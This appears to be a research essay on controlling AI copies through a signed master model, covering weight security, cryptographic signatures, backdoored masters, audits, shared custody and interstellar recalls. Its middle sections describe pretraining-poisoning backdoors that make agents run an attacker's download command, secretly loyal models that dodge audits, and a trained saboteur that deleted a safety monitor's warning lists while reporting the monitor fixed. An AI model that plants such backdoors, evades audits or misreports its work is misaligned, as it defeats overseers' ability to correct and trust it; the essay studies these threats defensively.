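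The strongest protections are still proposals. RAND's level 5 would put the weights in a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no function for outputting them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered level 5 unattainable. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force includes security staff from leading AI developers, want to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard, published in March 2026, requires chips that run only signed code and control access to their own memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the server's main processor for part of this.

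Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper is likewise a design. It covers only the running of finished models, not how a developer handles its weights elsewhere, and warns that an insecure backup could defeat the whole system. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. This practice would not meet even RAND's level 2.

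The draft standard classifies an AI that tries to smuggle out its own weights as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against foreign spies would also work against such an AI, but Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions. The master-copy design needs those measures, because an AI that writes the enclave's software or administers the key-release service is much better placed than a spy to smuggle the weights out.

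### Where enforcement stops

The chain protects the weights only while they remain secret. Anyone with an unencrypted copy can run it on software that doesn't check signatures or require a key. RAND cites reports about Meta and Mistral in counting at least one and arguably two cases by 2024 in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently. RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

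Hardware could in principle stop a stolen copy from running, but only if every sufficiently powerful chip blocked unapproved models. An enclave only lets a custodian withhold the key from an unapproved machine, which can still run anything its owner already has. To stop stolen copies from running, chip makers around the world would have to build in the restriction, and somebody would have to find and retire the older chips. The restriction would fail if even one country made chips without it.

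An outside competitor, like an agent within the population, can also approximate a model by training another one on its answers. RAND recommends blocking patterns of questions that look like an attempt to do this, even when they are spread over many accounts. The draft standard suggests revealing less, for example by returning the model's answer without its reasoning. Both measures make imitation slower and more expensive, but a useful service still has to give answers, and others can train models on them.

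Someone could also rebuild a similar model from know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the methods behind a model, unlike its weights, are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that people can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. Signatures and enclaves cannot prevent this rebuilding. The copying rules can at best cover one set of weights and its approved successors, so controlling all AI systems with the same abilities would take other methods.

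Finally, the hardware may have flaws. Attestation depends on the secret key inside the root of trust. If that key leaks, an attacker can make an ordinary computer claim to be an approved enclave, and the key-release service will send it the key to decrypt the weights. Someone who tampers with a chip during manufacture could add a hidden way around every later check. Thiergart and colleagues also note that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. This is a serious gap when a developer's weights run in a customer's building, where the customer has unlimited time alone with the machine.

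Engineers can reduce the damage by using more than one product. The draft standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The same reasoning would favour requiring two different kinds of hardware to approve each key release.

### Why no scheme can last forever

A signature scheme relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. Guessing the secret key is infeasible. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second for a trillion years would test about 3 × 10³⁷ of the more than 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys. The danger is that someone will find a shortcut, and nobody has proved this impossible for any scheme in practical use.

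Shortcuts do turn up in widely used cryptography. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, but both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so years of use had not shown that the affected systems were sound.

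Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) announced that the companies supported a faster move to the standards that the US agency NIST has adopted. According to the statement, these standards rest on different mathematics from current cryptography and do not share its weaknesses.

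Newer schemes can fail as well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code to check that it recovers keys and signs messages. Public testing succeeded in finding the flaw before people depended on the scheme, but testing cannot show that a scheme will hold for a million years.

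If there were a 1% chance per century that someone breaks a signature scheme, the scheme would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. An institution that hoped to preserve a master for a million years would have to replace its signature scheme many times.

### Replacing a scheme without losing trust

A custodian can replace a scheme safely if it starts while the old one still works. The order of the steps is important:

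1. The custodian creates a key pair for the new scheme and signs the new public key with the old secret key. Anyone who trusts the old key can now trust the new one.
2. It checks the stored master against the old signature, hashes the file again (with a new hash function if necessary) and signs the result with the new key.
3. For a while, it publishes both signatures and requires every updated server to check both.
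4. Once all the servers can check the new signature, they stop accepting the old scheme alone.

Maruseac and colleagues describe a format that keeps the signature in a separate file, so the custodian can add a new signature without changing the weights. The format also works with several kinds of keys and certificates.

If someone breaks the old scheme before the first step, they can forge the handover and name their own key as the successor. Cryptography alone can't then show which key is genuine. The custodian would have to rely on evidence outside the broken scheme, such as master files at separate sites that still agree, or hashes that many independent people wrote down before the break. If the old hash function is still secure, those hashes can identify the right file even though its signature can no longer be trusted.

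The hardware is harder to change than the file. Under the draft standard, chips check their basic software with keys that the manufacturer builds in. If a chip's permanent circuits can check only a broken signature scheme, an attacker can sign malicious software that the chip will accept. No update can fully repair this flaw, so the custodian would have to replace the chip. Manufacturers can prepare by building in support for a second scheme, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop. A change of cryptography that takes months in software could therefore take much longer in hardware.

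Using several signature schemes at once gives the custodian time to replace one that is broken. Suppose servers require valid signatures from two schemes, each with a 1% chance per century of being broken, and the custodian replaces any broken scheme within ten years. An attacker then needs both to be broken within ten years of each other. If the breaks are independent, this takes five million years on average, compared with 10,000 years for a single scheme. With four schemes, it takes over two trillion years.

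The calculation assumes that the four schemes fail independently but, as with spare copies of the master, they may not. One mathematical discovery might break them all, particularly if a very capable AI were looking for it. The calculation also assumes that the custodian learns of each break. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, but an attacker would have strong reason to keep a break secret, and the custodian might go on trusting a broken scheme for centuries.

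Secrecy is even harder to maintain than authenticity, because a custodian can re-sign an old file but can't re-encrypt a copy that someone else has already taken. An attacker could store the encrypted weights, along with a recording of the message that released the decryption key, and wait for a way to break the encryption. This may not matter much to a company that replaces its model every year or two. But an institution that meant to keep one master for a million years would have to assume that anyone who had ever copied the encrypted file might eventually be able to run it.

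## When the master itself is corrupted

Signatures, votes, resets and repairs all depend on the master version being correct. If the master has a fault, these safeguards preserve it. Every new instance starts with the fault, every reset restores it, and a committee of copies will probably vote for it.

Suppose instances of one master decide claims at a country's benefits office. Things could go wrong in four ways:

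- The goal was wrong from the start. The designers rewarded quick decisions, and the master learned to reject complicated claims because rejecting them is quick.
- Somebody added a fault by accident. An update that taught the master a new law also made it mishandle claims from people with two surnames.
- Somebody planted a fault on purpose. An engineer trained the master to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase.
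- The custodian misuses the power to issue copies. A minister has 10,000 extra instances comb through the claims of political opponents for mistakes.

Checking the file against its approved hash reveals none of these. In the first three cases the custodian approved the faulty file, and in the last the file has no fault. Comparing the master with an earlier version may expose an accident or a planted fault, but it can't expose a goal that was wrong from the start, because no better version ever existed.

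### Thompson, SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic planted fault in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Programmers normally use the old version of a compiler to compile the new one, and Thompson's attack exploits this:

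1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes.
3. Compile this version, install it, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of both programs now looks clean, so nobody can find the attack by reading it. But every compiler built from that source with the installed compiler still contains the attack.

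AI developers are in a similar position, because they use their models to build the next ones. According to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has Claude models generate training data, write research code and assess newly trained models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a similar scenario, in which AI systems secretly loyal to one person ensure that later models share that loyalty. A thorough rewrite of the source might have defeated Thompson's compiler, which could only repeat a fixed trick, but a capable model could adapt to a new training procedure.

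The SolarWinds attack of 2020 put a backdoor into software that carried a valid signature. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, got into the computer that compiled Orion. When a compilation began, their program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, which first went out in March. The intruders exploited the backdoor at about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, and nobody exposed the attack until December.

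The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new threats. One file required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. An automated checker should have caught the mismatch, but a bug in the checker let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Many could not start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

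SolarWinds correctly signed updates that contained malicious code, and CrowdStrike delivered a faulty file to the right machines. A master-copy system would likewise distribute a bad master as efficiently as a good one.

### Planting a fault in a language model

A language model can have a backdoor too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. If the input contains a certain trigger phrase, the model does what the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally.

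An attacker can corrupt the master without access to the developer's computers, because models first learn from huge collections of web pages, a stage called pretraining, and anyone can publish a web page. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of text, of which they had planted 0.1%. In the more effective version of the attack, the planted documents read like ordinary technical writing and mentioned in passing that file paths containing the word "anthropic" require a certain command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it, so the attacker can change what the command does at any time. Hu and colleagues then used only clean data to train the models as agents.

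The backdoor survived. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that involved such a path. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. The backdoored models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they matched clean models on ability tests. Testing them straight after pretraining would have revealed little, because the behaviour emerged only when later training taught them to act as agents.

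The attack still worked occasionally when Hu and colleagues planted only one token in 200,000, or half a million tokens in all. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that a similar amount, 250 documents or about 420,000 tokens, was enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but that 100 documents were not. The same 250 worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger had read more than 20 times as much clean text. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant more text as models grow. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor in that study, one that made the model switch to German, so some backdoors are less durable than the one Hu and colleagues planted.

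This has already happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek then used that text to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a secret loyalty, in which a model schemes on someone's behalf in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. An accident can look much the same from outside. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of the company's founder, Elon Musk, before answering contested questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins.

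### What audits find

Anthropic expects narrow faults such as backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Tests on models with known faults support this.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent could question each model at length and then make ten guesses, one of which was right in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. But the gains largely disappeared for models that had learned their behaviour from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. These figures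 probably overstate the auditor's ability, because it knew that every model was hiding something. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on the same models from a small add-on that trains a model to describe what it has learned.

Backdoors are harder to find because the auditor also has to find the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes an auditor who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version for comparison. The researchers made about 800 backdoored models. Three automatic search methods never found a trigger, only general-purpose ways of getting round safeguards. Trying about 24,000 candidates one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An auditor who didn't know the trigger and had to try every combination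 of three tokens from that list would have about 14 trillion to test.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the closest experiment to the case of a corrupt custodian. They trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's views suggested that the act would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never when a different politician stood to benefit. Five standard methods of questioning the models failed to detect the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best success rate was 17%.

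Screening the training data worked better. In a sample from a mixture that was one-eighth poisoned, five of the seven conversations that a monitoring model rated most suspicious were poisoned. When about 3% of the mixture was poisoned, one of the three rated most suspicious was, which would still have been enough to start an investigation. However, Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A custodian who plants the loyalty also controls the data that auditors see.

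Audits work much better on a model that doesn't hide. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. One of them, when asked to repair a crashed safety monitor, deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent correctly distinguished these three from two harmless models within two hours. The agent alone would have caught only one, because its summaries of thousands of test conversations left out the incriminating ones. Treutlein and colleagues did not test saboteurs that had learned to conceal themselves.

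Unlike most of these auditors, a custodian has the previous master to compare against. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares a suspect model with the one it came from. The best method in the paper subtracts one set of weights from the other and translates the difference into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that gave the backdoor away. But the researchers knew which word to look for. An attacker can also defeat comparisons of outputs and internal activity by training the model to match the original on ordinary text, and defeat comparisons of weights by rearranging the network's hidden units. No single method withstood both attacks. The comparison also needs a clean original, so it can't find anything that entered during pretraining and is present in both versions.

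Petrowitsch and colleagues add that attackers can in principle make backdoors undetectable, so no audit can guarantee that a master is clean. A custodian therefore has to plan for a corrupted master passing the audit.

### One large failure or many small ones

Engineers call the damage a single failure can do its "blast radius". A faulty master initially has a larger blast radius than a faulty self-copying instance, because it affects the whole population rather than one line of descendants.

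Suppose a population consists of 1,000 separate self-copying lines, each with an independent 1% chance per year of developing a fault that costs $1 million. Now suppose instead that all the instances come from one master, which has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that costs $1 million in each of the 1,000 places, or $1 billion in total.

| | 1,000 separate lines | One master |
|---|---|---|
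| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing over $20 million in a year | 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of losing $1 billion in one year at least once in a century | practically zero | 63% |

The averages are equal, but an organisation can budget for a loss of about $10 million every year, whereas a sudden loss of $1 billion might destroy it. Damage also tends to grow faster than the number of failures. If one benefits office stops working, the others can take on its claims, but if every office stops, nobody can. If harm grows with the square of the number of faulty lines, using a master causes 91 times as much harm on average. The custodian would have to cut the yearly chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.01% to make the average harm equal.

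This reduction may be achievable for visible faults. The custodian can check one file with all the resources that the owners of 1,000 lines would have used to check theirs, and a staged release would catch many of the remaining faults early. Given the audit results, the reduction seems much less likely for deliberately hidden faults, since a backdoor can stay inactive throughout a staged release.

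But the example makes the self-copying population look safer than it is, because it assumes that the lines stay separate. A fault that helps instances copy themselves can spread to the whole population, with no custodian to correct it. With a master, the custodian can replace one file and restart every instance, as long as the faulty instances can't prevent this. CrowdStrike's crashed computers show that a fault can block its own repair without any intent.

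### Several custodians

The simplest way to limit what one dishonest custodian can do is to appoint several. Five organisations could each hold a secret key, and servers could accept a new master only if at least three of them had signed it. Suppose each custodian has an independent 2% chance per year of turning dishonest or having its key stolen. A single custodian would then fail about once in 50 years, but at least three of the five would fail in the same year only about once in 13,000 years.

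Requiring more signatures makes the system safer but slower. If each of five custodians is out of reach 5% of the time, at least three can sign 99.9% of the time, but all five can sign only 77% of the time. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, already uses shared custody. At least three of seven trusted outsiders must attend each ceremony at which it uses the key that anchors the security of those names. In February 2020, a jammed safe delayed one ceremony by several days. The delay did no harm because ICANN plans its ceremonies well ahead, but a similar delay would matter if custodians were trying to replace a master that was doing damage.

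The custodians must also be independent in practice. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Five key-holders who report to the same chief executive may provide little more protection than one.

Shared custody would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack if every custodian had signed whatever the same infected computer produced. Each custodian needs its own evidence, such as tests that the others haven't seen.

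A three-signature rule for changing the master also doesn't stop the minister in the benefits example, who never changed it, unless the rule covers starting instances too. A service that opens thousands of sessions a minute can't collect three signatures for each one. The custodians could instead approve quotas, such as 50,000 instances for benefit claims this month, together with the instructions those instances receive. The minister would then need two more custodians to agree to the 10,000 extra instances. An honest office facing a sudden rise in claims would also have to wait for their approval.

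### Rebuilding the master independently

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out how to detect Thompson's attack with a method called diverse double-compiling. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted, the final product should match it bit for bit. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

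A second team could likewise repeat a model's training from the same data and code. The weights would match exactly only if both teams used the data in the same order and prevented rounding differences. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights or swapped the file after the recorded procedure. But if the data contained 250 poisoned documents, the second model would have the same backdoor. To find the backdoor, a team would have to train a model on separately collected data, and that model would also differ from the first in many harmless ways.

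A full rebuild roughly doubles the cost of training and may delay a release by months. Spot checks are cheaper. A second team could pick at random 50 of 1,000 stretches of training between saved checkpoints and repeat only those. The team would have about a 95% chance of noticing if an intruder had interfered with 60 stretches, but only a 5% chance if the intruder had interfered with one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the checkpoints saved during training, to guard against swapped models.

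### Different masters and old versions

A custodian could also divide the work among masters that separate teams built in different ways. With three masters in the earlier example, each running a third of the population, the chance of losing everything in a given year falls from 1% to one in a million, but the chance of losing at least a third rises to 3%. The average loss stays the same.

This assumes that the masters fail independently, which the studies of language models voting together make doubtful. Poisoned text on the public web could reach all three through their training data. Different masters might also give different decisions to two people with identical claims, and somebody would have to decide which master was right. If the office sends more work to whichever master claimants like best, selection between masters begins again.

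Keeping old masters offline, on drives with no network connection, protects them from an intruder who can reach everything else. It also preserves the clean original needed for Petrowitsch's comparison. But it is hard to know how far back to go. Some of SolarWinds' customers ran infected software for about nine months before anyone noticed. If a backdoor entered during pretraining, every master descended from that training run may have it, and the last clean version could be several years old. At the benefits office, that version would not reflect laws passed since then. Fetching and checking it might take days, during which the office would have to close or keep using the suspect master. An archive therefore helps most after a recent accident and does not help if the goal was wrong from the start.

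### Who holds the master

Shared custody spreads the power to copy among a few organisations, but that power is still far more concentrated than if every instance could copy itself. The argument for accepting this concentration is that uncontrolled copying also determines the future, but nobody chooses the result. Karnofsky describes how competition between advanced societies might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings, which might do little except strive for resources. To prevent this, someone must have the power to refuse copies.

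Central control could also protect values and institutions worth keeping. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive in the long run. For example, a country could staff its ministries with instances of a master that refuses to help cancel an election.

But the same servers could run a master that refuses to help a ruler stay in power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks, who could disobey. Karnofsky lists death and generational turnover among the main reasons no ruler has managed to keep a society fixed, and notes that digital people need not age. Powerful digital people could also make many copies of themselves to monitor everybody else. Finnveden and colleagues think an already dominant institution might keep its position just by watching other people closely enough to stop them from building weapons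 of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling space on their own. This would make the institution almost impossible to remove, whether it was good or bad.

Lamerton and Roger cite an argument that AI systems secretly loyal to the head of an institution could make a coup much easier. Published risk assessments do not always cover this threat. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 finds a "very low but not negligible" risk from the model's own actions, but excludes threats in which deliberate harm by people is central. That limit is reasonable for a report about a model, but someone outside the company would have to assess the custodian.

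Karnofsky also points out that a society may need only a few years to make lock-in permanent, whereas one that avoids lock-in has to keep avoiding it, because it will have many later chances to change its mind. This favours safeguards under which approval of a master lapses unless people renew it. The master's signature could expire after four years, for example, and servers could then refuse to start instances from it until an elected body had approved it again or chosen another.

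Expiry would separate control over who starts instances from control over what they value, which the design otherwise tends to combine. Preventing runaway copying requires the first, but it doesn't require the same people to decide the instances' values, or to decide them permanently. The separation could still fail if the elected body couldn't agree. Every service that depended on the master would then stop, so the body would be under great pressure to renew the existing master. It could also fail if a custodian influenced the vote by threatening not to start new instances.

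## Master copies across interstellar distances

A custodian on Earth could start every AI instance on the planet, but could not do this for a civilisation that had spread to other stars. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It would take about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Requesting a new instance and getting an answer takes twice as long, which is up to 44 minutes from Mars and more than eight years from Proxima Centauri. An engineer could put up with the first delay, but not the second if they needed the instance to deal with a leaking reactor.

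Each settlement around another star needs a local master and a custodian with authority to copy it. The population then has many germlines instead of one, so natural selection can return. If the masters come to differ, those whose settlements establish more new settlements will become more common.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that an institution with a very complex goal would have a central source decide what the goal requires, as far as the speed of light allows, and have AI systems elsewhere follow its rulings. The institution could then put a lot of effort into getting each ruling right, and everyone could coordinate around that ruling. If every region kept its own version of the values, the versions might diverge slightly and lead to conflict. Because a single interpreter would be a single point of failure, they would use several, who would settle their disagreements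 before anyone acted on the result.

Relying on a central master copy could work for a civilisation that left Earth only to survive the planet's end, which they note could stay within a few neighbouring solar systems. A colony 100 light years away would wait two centuries for a ruling. The centre could still decide lasting questions, such as whether software copies should have the vote, but its answer would come too late for urgent ones, such as how to handle an election next week.

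### A recall that takes a century

Suppose home and a colony 100 light years away run the same master, and the colony starts a million instances a year. Engineers at home discover that the master plays down safety problems when it reports to supervisors.

- **Year 0:** Home sends a warning and starts work on a correction.
- **Year 2:** Home sends the corrected master.
- **Year 100:** The warning reaches the colony.
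- **Year 102:** The corrected master arrives, and the colony starts testing it.
- **Year 103:** The colony installs it and restarts every instance.
- **Year 203:** Home learns that the recall worked.

If the colony keeps its old master running until year 103, it makes 103 million faulty instances after home finds the fault. Stopping at the first warning would prevent only three million of them and would leave the colony without new instances for three years.

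The delay matters much less if the fault came in a recent update. Updates and recalls travel at the same speed, so if home finds the fault five years after sending the update, the recall arrives five years after the update. A colony that stored each update for ten years before installing it would never run the faulty version. Home would in effect be testing updates for the colony, but it would miss faults that appear only under the colony's conditions. The colony's report of such a fault would take a century to reach home, and the correction would take another century to come back.

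The colony also has to decide whether the recall is genuine. It has received a validly signed message about a fault that its own instances have not noticed, with a replacement master attached. An attacker trying to take over the colony would send the same message that home's engineers would send in a real recall. The signature shows only that the sender had home's secret key or had broken the signature scheme. Asking home to confirm the message would take 200 years.

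Waiting can help the colony detect a forged recall. If people at home notice the theft of their key after three years, their warning arrives at most three years after any forgery the thief sent from home. Waiting doesn't help against an attacker near the colony whom nobody at home knows about, or against a hostile new government at home that holds the real keys. If the recall is genuine, each year of waiting adds a million faulty instances. The colony's AI instances are also poor judges of the recall, since the alleged fault is in their own judgement.

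Home could send the replacement master with evidence that the colony can check, such as situations in which the old master misleads its supervisors. The colony could test an isolated instance of the old master in these situations. This would confirm the fault but not the safety of the replacement, because an attacker could report a real fault and attach a master with a worse one. The colony might do best to accept the diagnosis and make its own repair, if its rules allow local changes.

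### Three ways to run a local master

| | Frozen master | Signed updates from home | Local updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unity** | Same file everywhere | Same sequence of versions, received at different times | Masters can diverge without limit |
| **Adaptation** | Only through context and memory | Slow, and based on old news | Fast and local |
| **Selection between settlements** | Very little | Can favour settlements that ignore updates | Strong if there are many generations |

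Freezing the master protects a settlement from forged updates because the settlement no longer accepts any updates. It also blocks genuine recalls, so the colony in the example would keep making faulty instances indefinitely.

With signed updates, two colonies each 100 light years from home run the same version at the same time, a century behind home. The weak point is that a colony can ignore an update. If home sends an update that limits expansion, a colony that ignores it may found more colonies than one that complies, and can pass its old master version on to them.

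Local updates let a settlement repair faults and learn, but they also allow the kind of competition that Hanson (1998) analyses in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Hanson assumes that colonists' values are diverse or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that colonization continues long enough. Under these assumptions, the leading edge of colonization comes to consist of those who can sustain the highest average speed. On average, only one of the "seeds" launched by each colony there survives to found another, so growth only just makes up for losses. Settlers who spend resources on anything that slows them down fall behind. Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Identical frozen masters would be an unusually strong form of coordination.

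Selection also needs many generations, and there may be only a few. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching probes directly at distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. Each probe would carry a replicator of perhaps 30 grams, which would build a new launch site on arrival. Two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every reachable star, whereas crossing just our Galaxy in hops of five light years would take 20,000. In three generations, the habit in the earlier example, which had a 10% copying advantage, would spread only from 1% to 1.3%.

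Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that one civilisation could plausibly keep its colonies' motives uniform. *Space races* cautions that their plan is not optimised for speed, so competition within the civilisation might lead to different strategies. Having few generations of settlements also doesn't prevent drift within each one, because a settlement that updates its master every year will make a million changes in a million years, even if it never founds another.

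Carl Shulman argued on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that colonists need not give up their values to keep pace, because they could expand at nearly full speed and pursue their other goals once the reachable galaxies were full. The instructions for doing so would take up very little of a probe's mass. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years. Shulman also suggested that the instructions could simply tell probes to obey later orders from behind the frontier. This would allow signed updates but also expose the probes to forged orders.

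### Whether copying errors would end a line of probes

Writers on alien life have debated for decades whether self-replicating probes could copy themselves accurately enough to fill a galaxy. If they could, their apparent absence here is one form of the Fermi paradox. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that lineages of probes deteriorate over generations. The argument is based on ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level. Below a critical accuracy, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

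Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which a probe of generation n works at a fraction S of its original quality and takes T years to build its successors:

S = qⁿ and T = k ÷ (S − S_d)

Here q is the fraction of quality that survives each round of copying, S_d is the quality at which copying stops, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes a loss of 5% per generation, a breakdown at 10% quality and hops of five light years. The probes then cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light years. Without the errors, they would cover 225 light years in about 45,000 years.

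Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations would prevent such a catastrophe. Codes alone don't solve the problem in Kowald's model, where the factories get worse "without a single bit being changed" in the software. Ellery also suggests precise measurement and calibration, which is a better answer. Small errors would add up if every machine copied its ruler from its parent's. Setting each ruler by the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same everywhere, would give every generation the same standard. A settlement would need both error-correcting codes and calibration, since a perfect master is useless if the local factories can no longer make chips to run it.

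Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but doubts that anyone would want to. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most would care mainly about nearby stars, and would accept less accurate copying to get results sooner. This is plausible for explorers, but an institution that wanted to preserve its values for a trillion years would have strong reason to put accuracy ahead of speed. Longer jumps would also help, because they would reduce the number of generations. Even at Kowald's 5% loss per generation, a probe three generations from home would keep 86% of its original quality.

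To explain the Fermi paradox, Kowald's argument also has to hold for practically every civilisation. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer David Kipping. If probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light had begun spreading from only one galaxy in 240,000, they would have filled half the universe by now. Kipping left mutation out to keep the model simple, so the calculation doesn't show whether the copies would stay accurate.

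Ellery and Eiben had been more cautious about error correction, allowing that copying errors could eventually appear if a population outgrew its generation limit. Some mutants might then prey on other probes. Ellery argues that predator and prey numbers would rise and fall in cycles without either dying out. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, likewise find that mutated probes can't explain the Fermi paradox. They discuss a built-in kill code, like the self-destruction of a damaged cell, but warn that mutation could weaken it. A custodian therefore can't rely on a dangerous mutant dying out by itself or on its kill switch working.

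### Voting when messages take centuries

Settlements could use a Byzantine agreement protocol to agree on a change to their masters, even if some of them lied about what the others had proposed. With four settlements, one of them faulty, the basic method takes two rounds of messages, or 200 years if the settlements are 100 light years apart. With seven settlements, two of them faulty, it takes three rounds, or 300 years at the same distance.

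The protocol works only if the number of faulty members stays within the limit until it finishes. Suppose each of four settlements has an independent 0.1% chance per year of turning disloyal. The chance that at least two do so during a vote is negligible if the vote takes an hour, but 15% if it takes 200 years. If a settlement falls silent, the others can't tell whether it has rebelled, died out or lost its transmitter.

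Agreement is therefore most useful for slow constitutional changes. The settlements could approve an update with a start date far enough ahead for everyone to hear the result, then all switch in the same year. In an emergency, a settlement has to act alone or with its nearest neighbours.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest fixing rules in advance for settlements that have lost touch entirely. If two groups met again after developing different ways of pursuing the same goal, they could use a perfectly preserved procedure to settle their differences. They could begin by comparing fingerprints of their founding masters. A match would show that both groups still had the same file, but not that either group still followed the instructions in it.

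### Regions beyond contact

Some settlements will lose touch permanently, because the expansion of space is accelerating and carrying distant galaxies apart. Figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply that a signal sent today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.7 billion light years away. This assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant.

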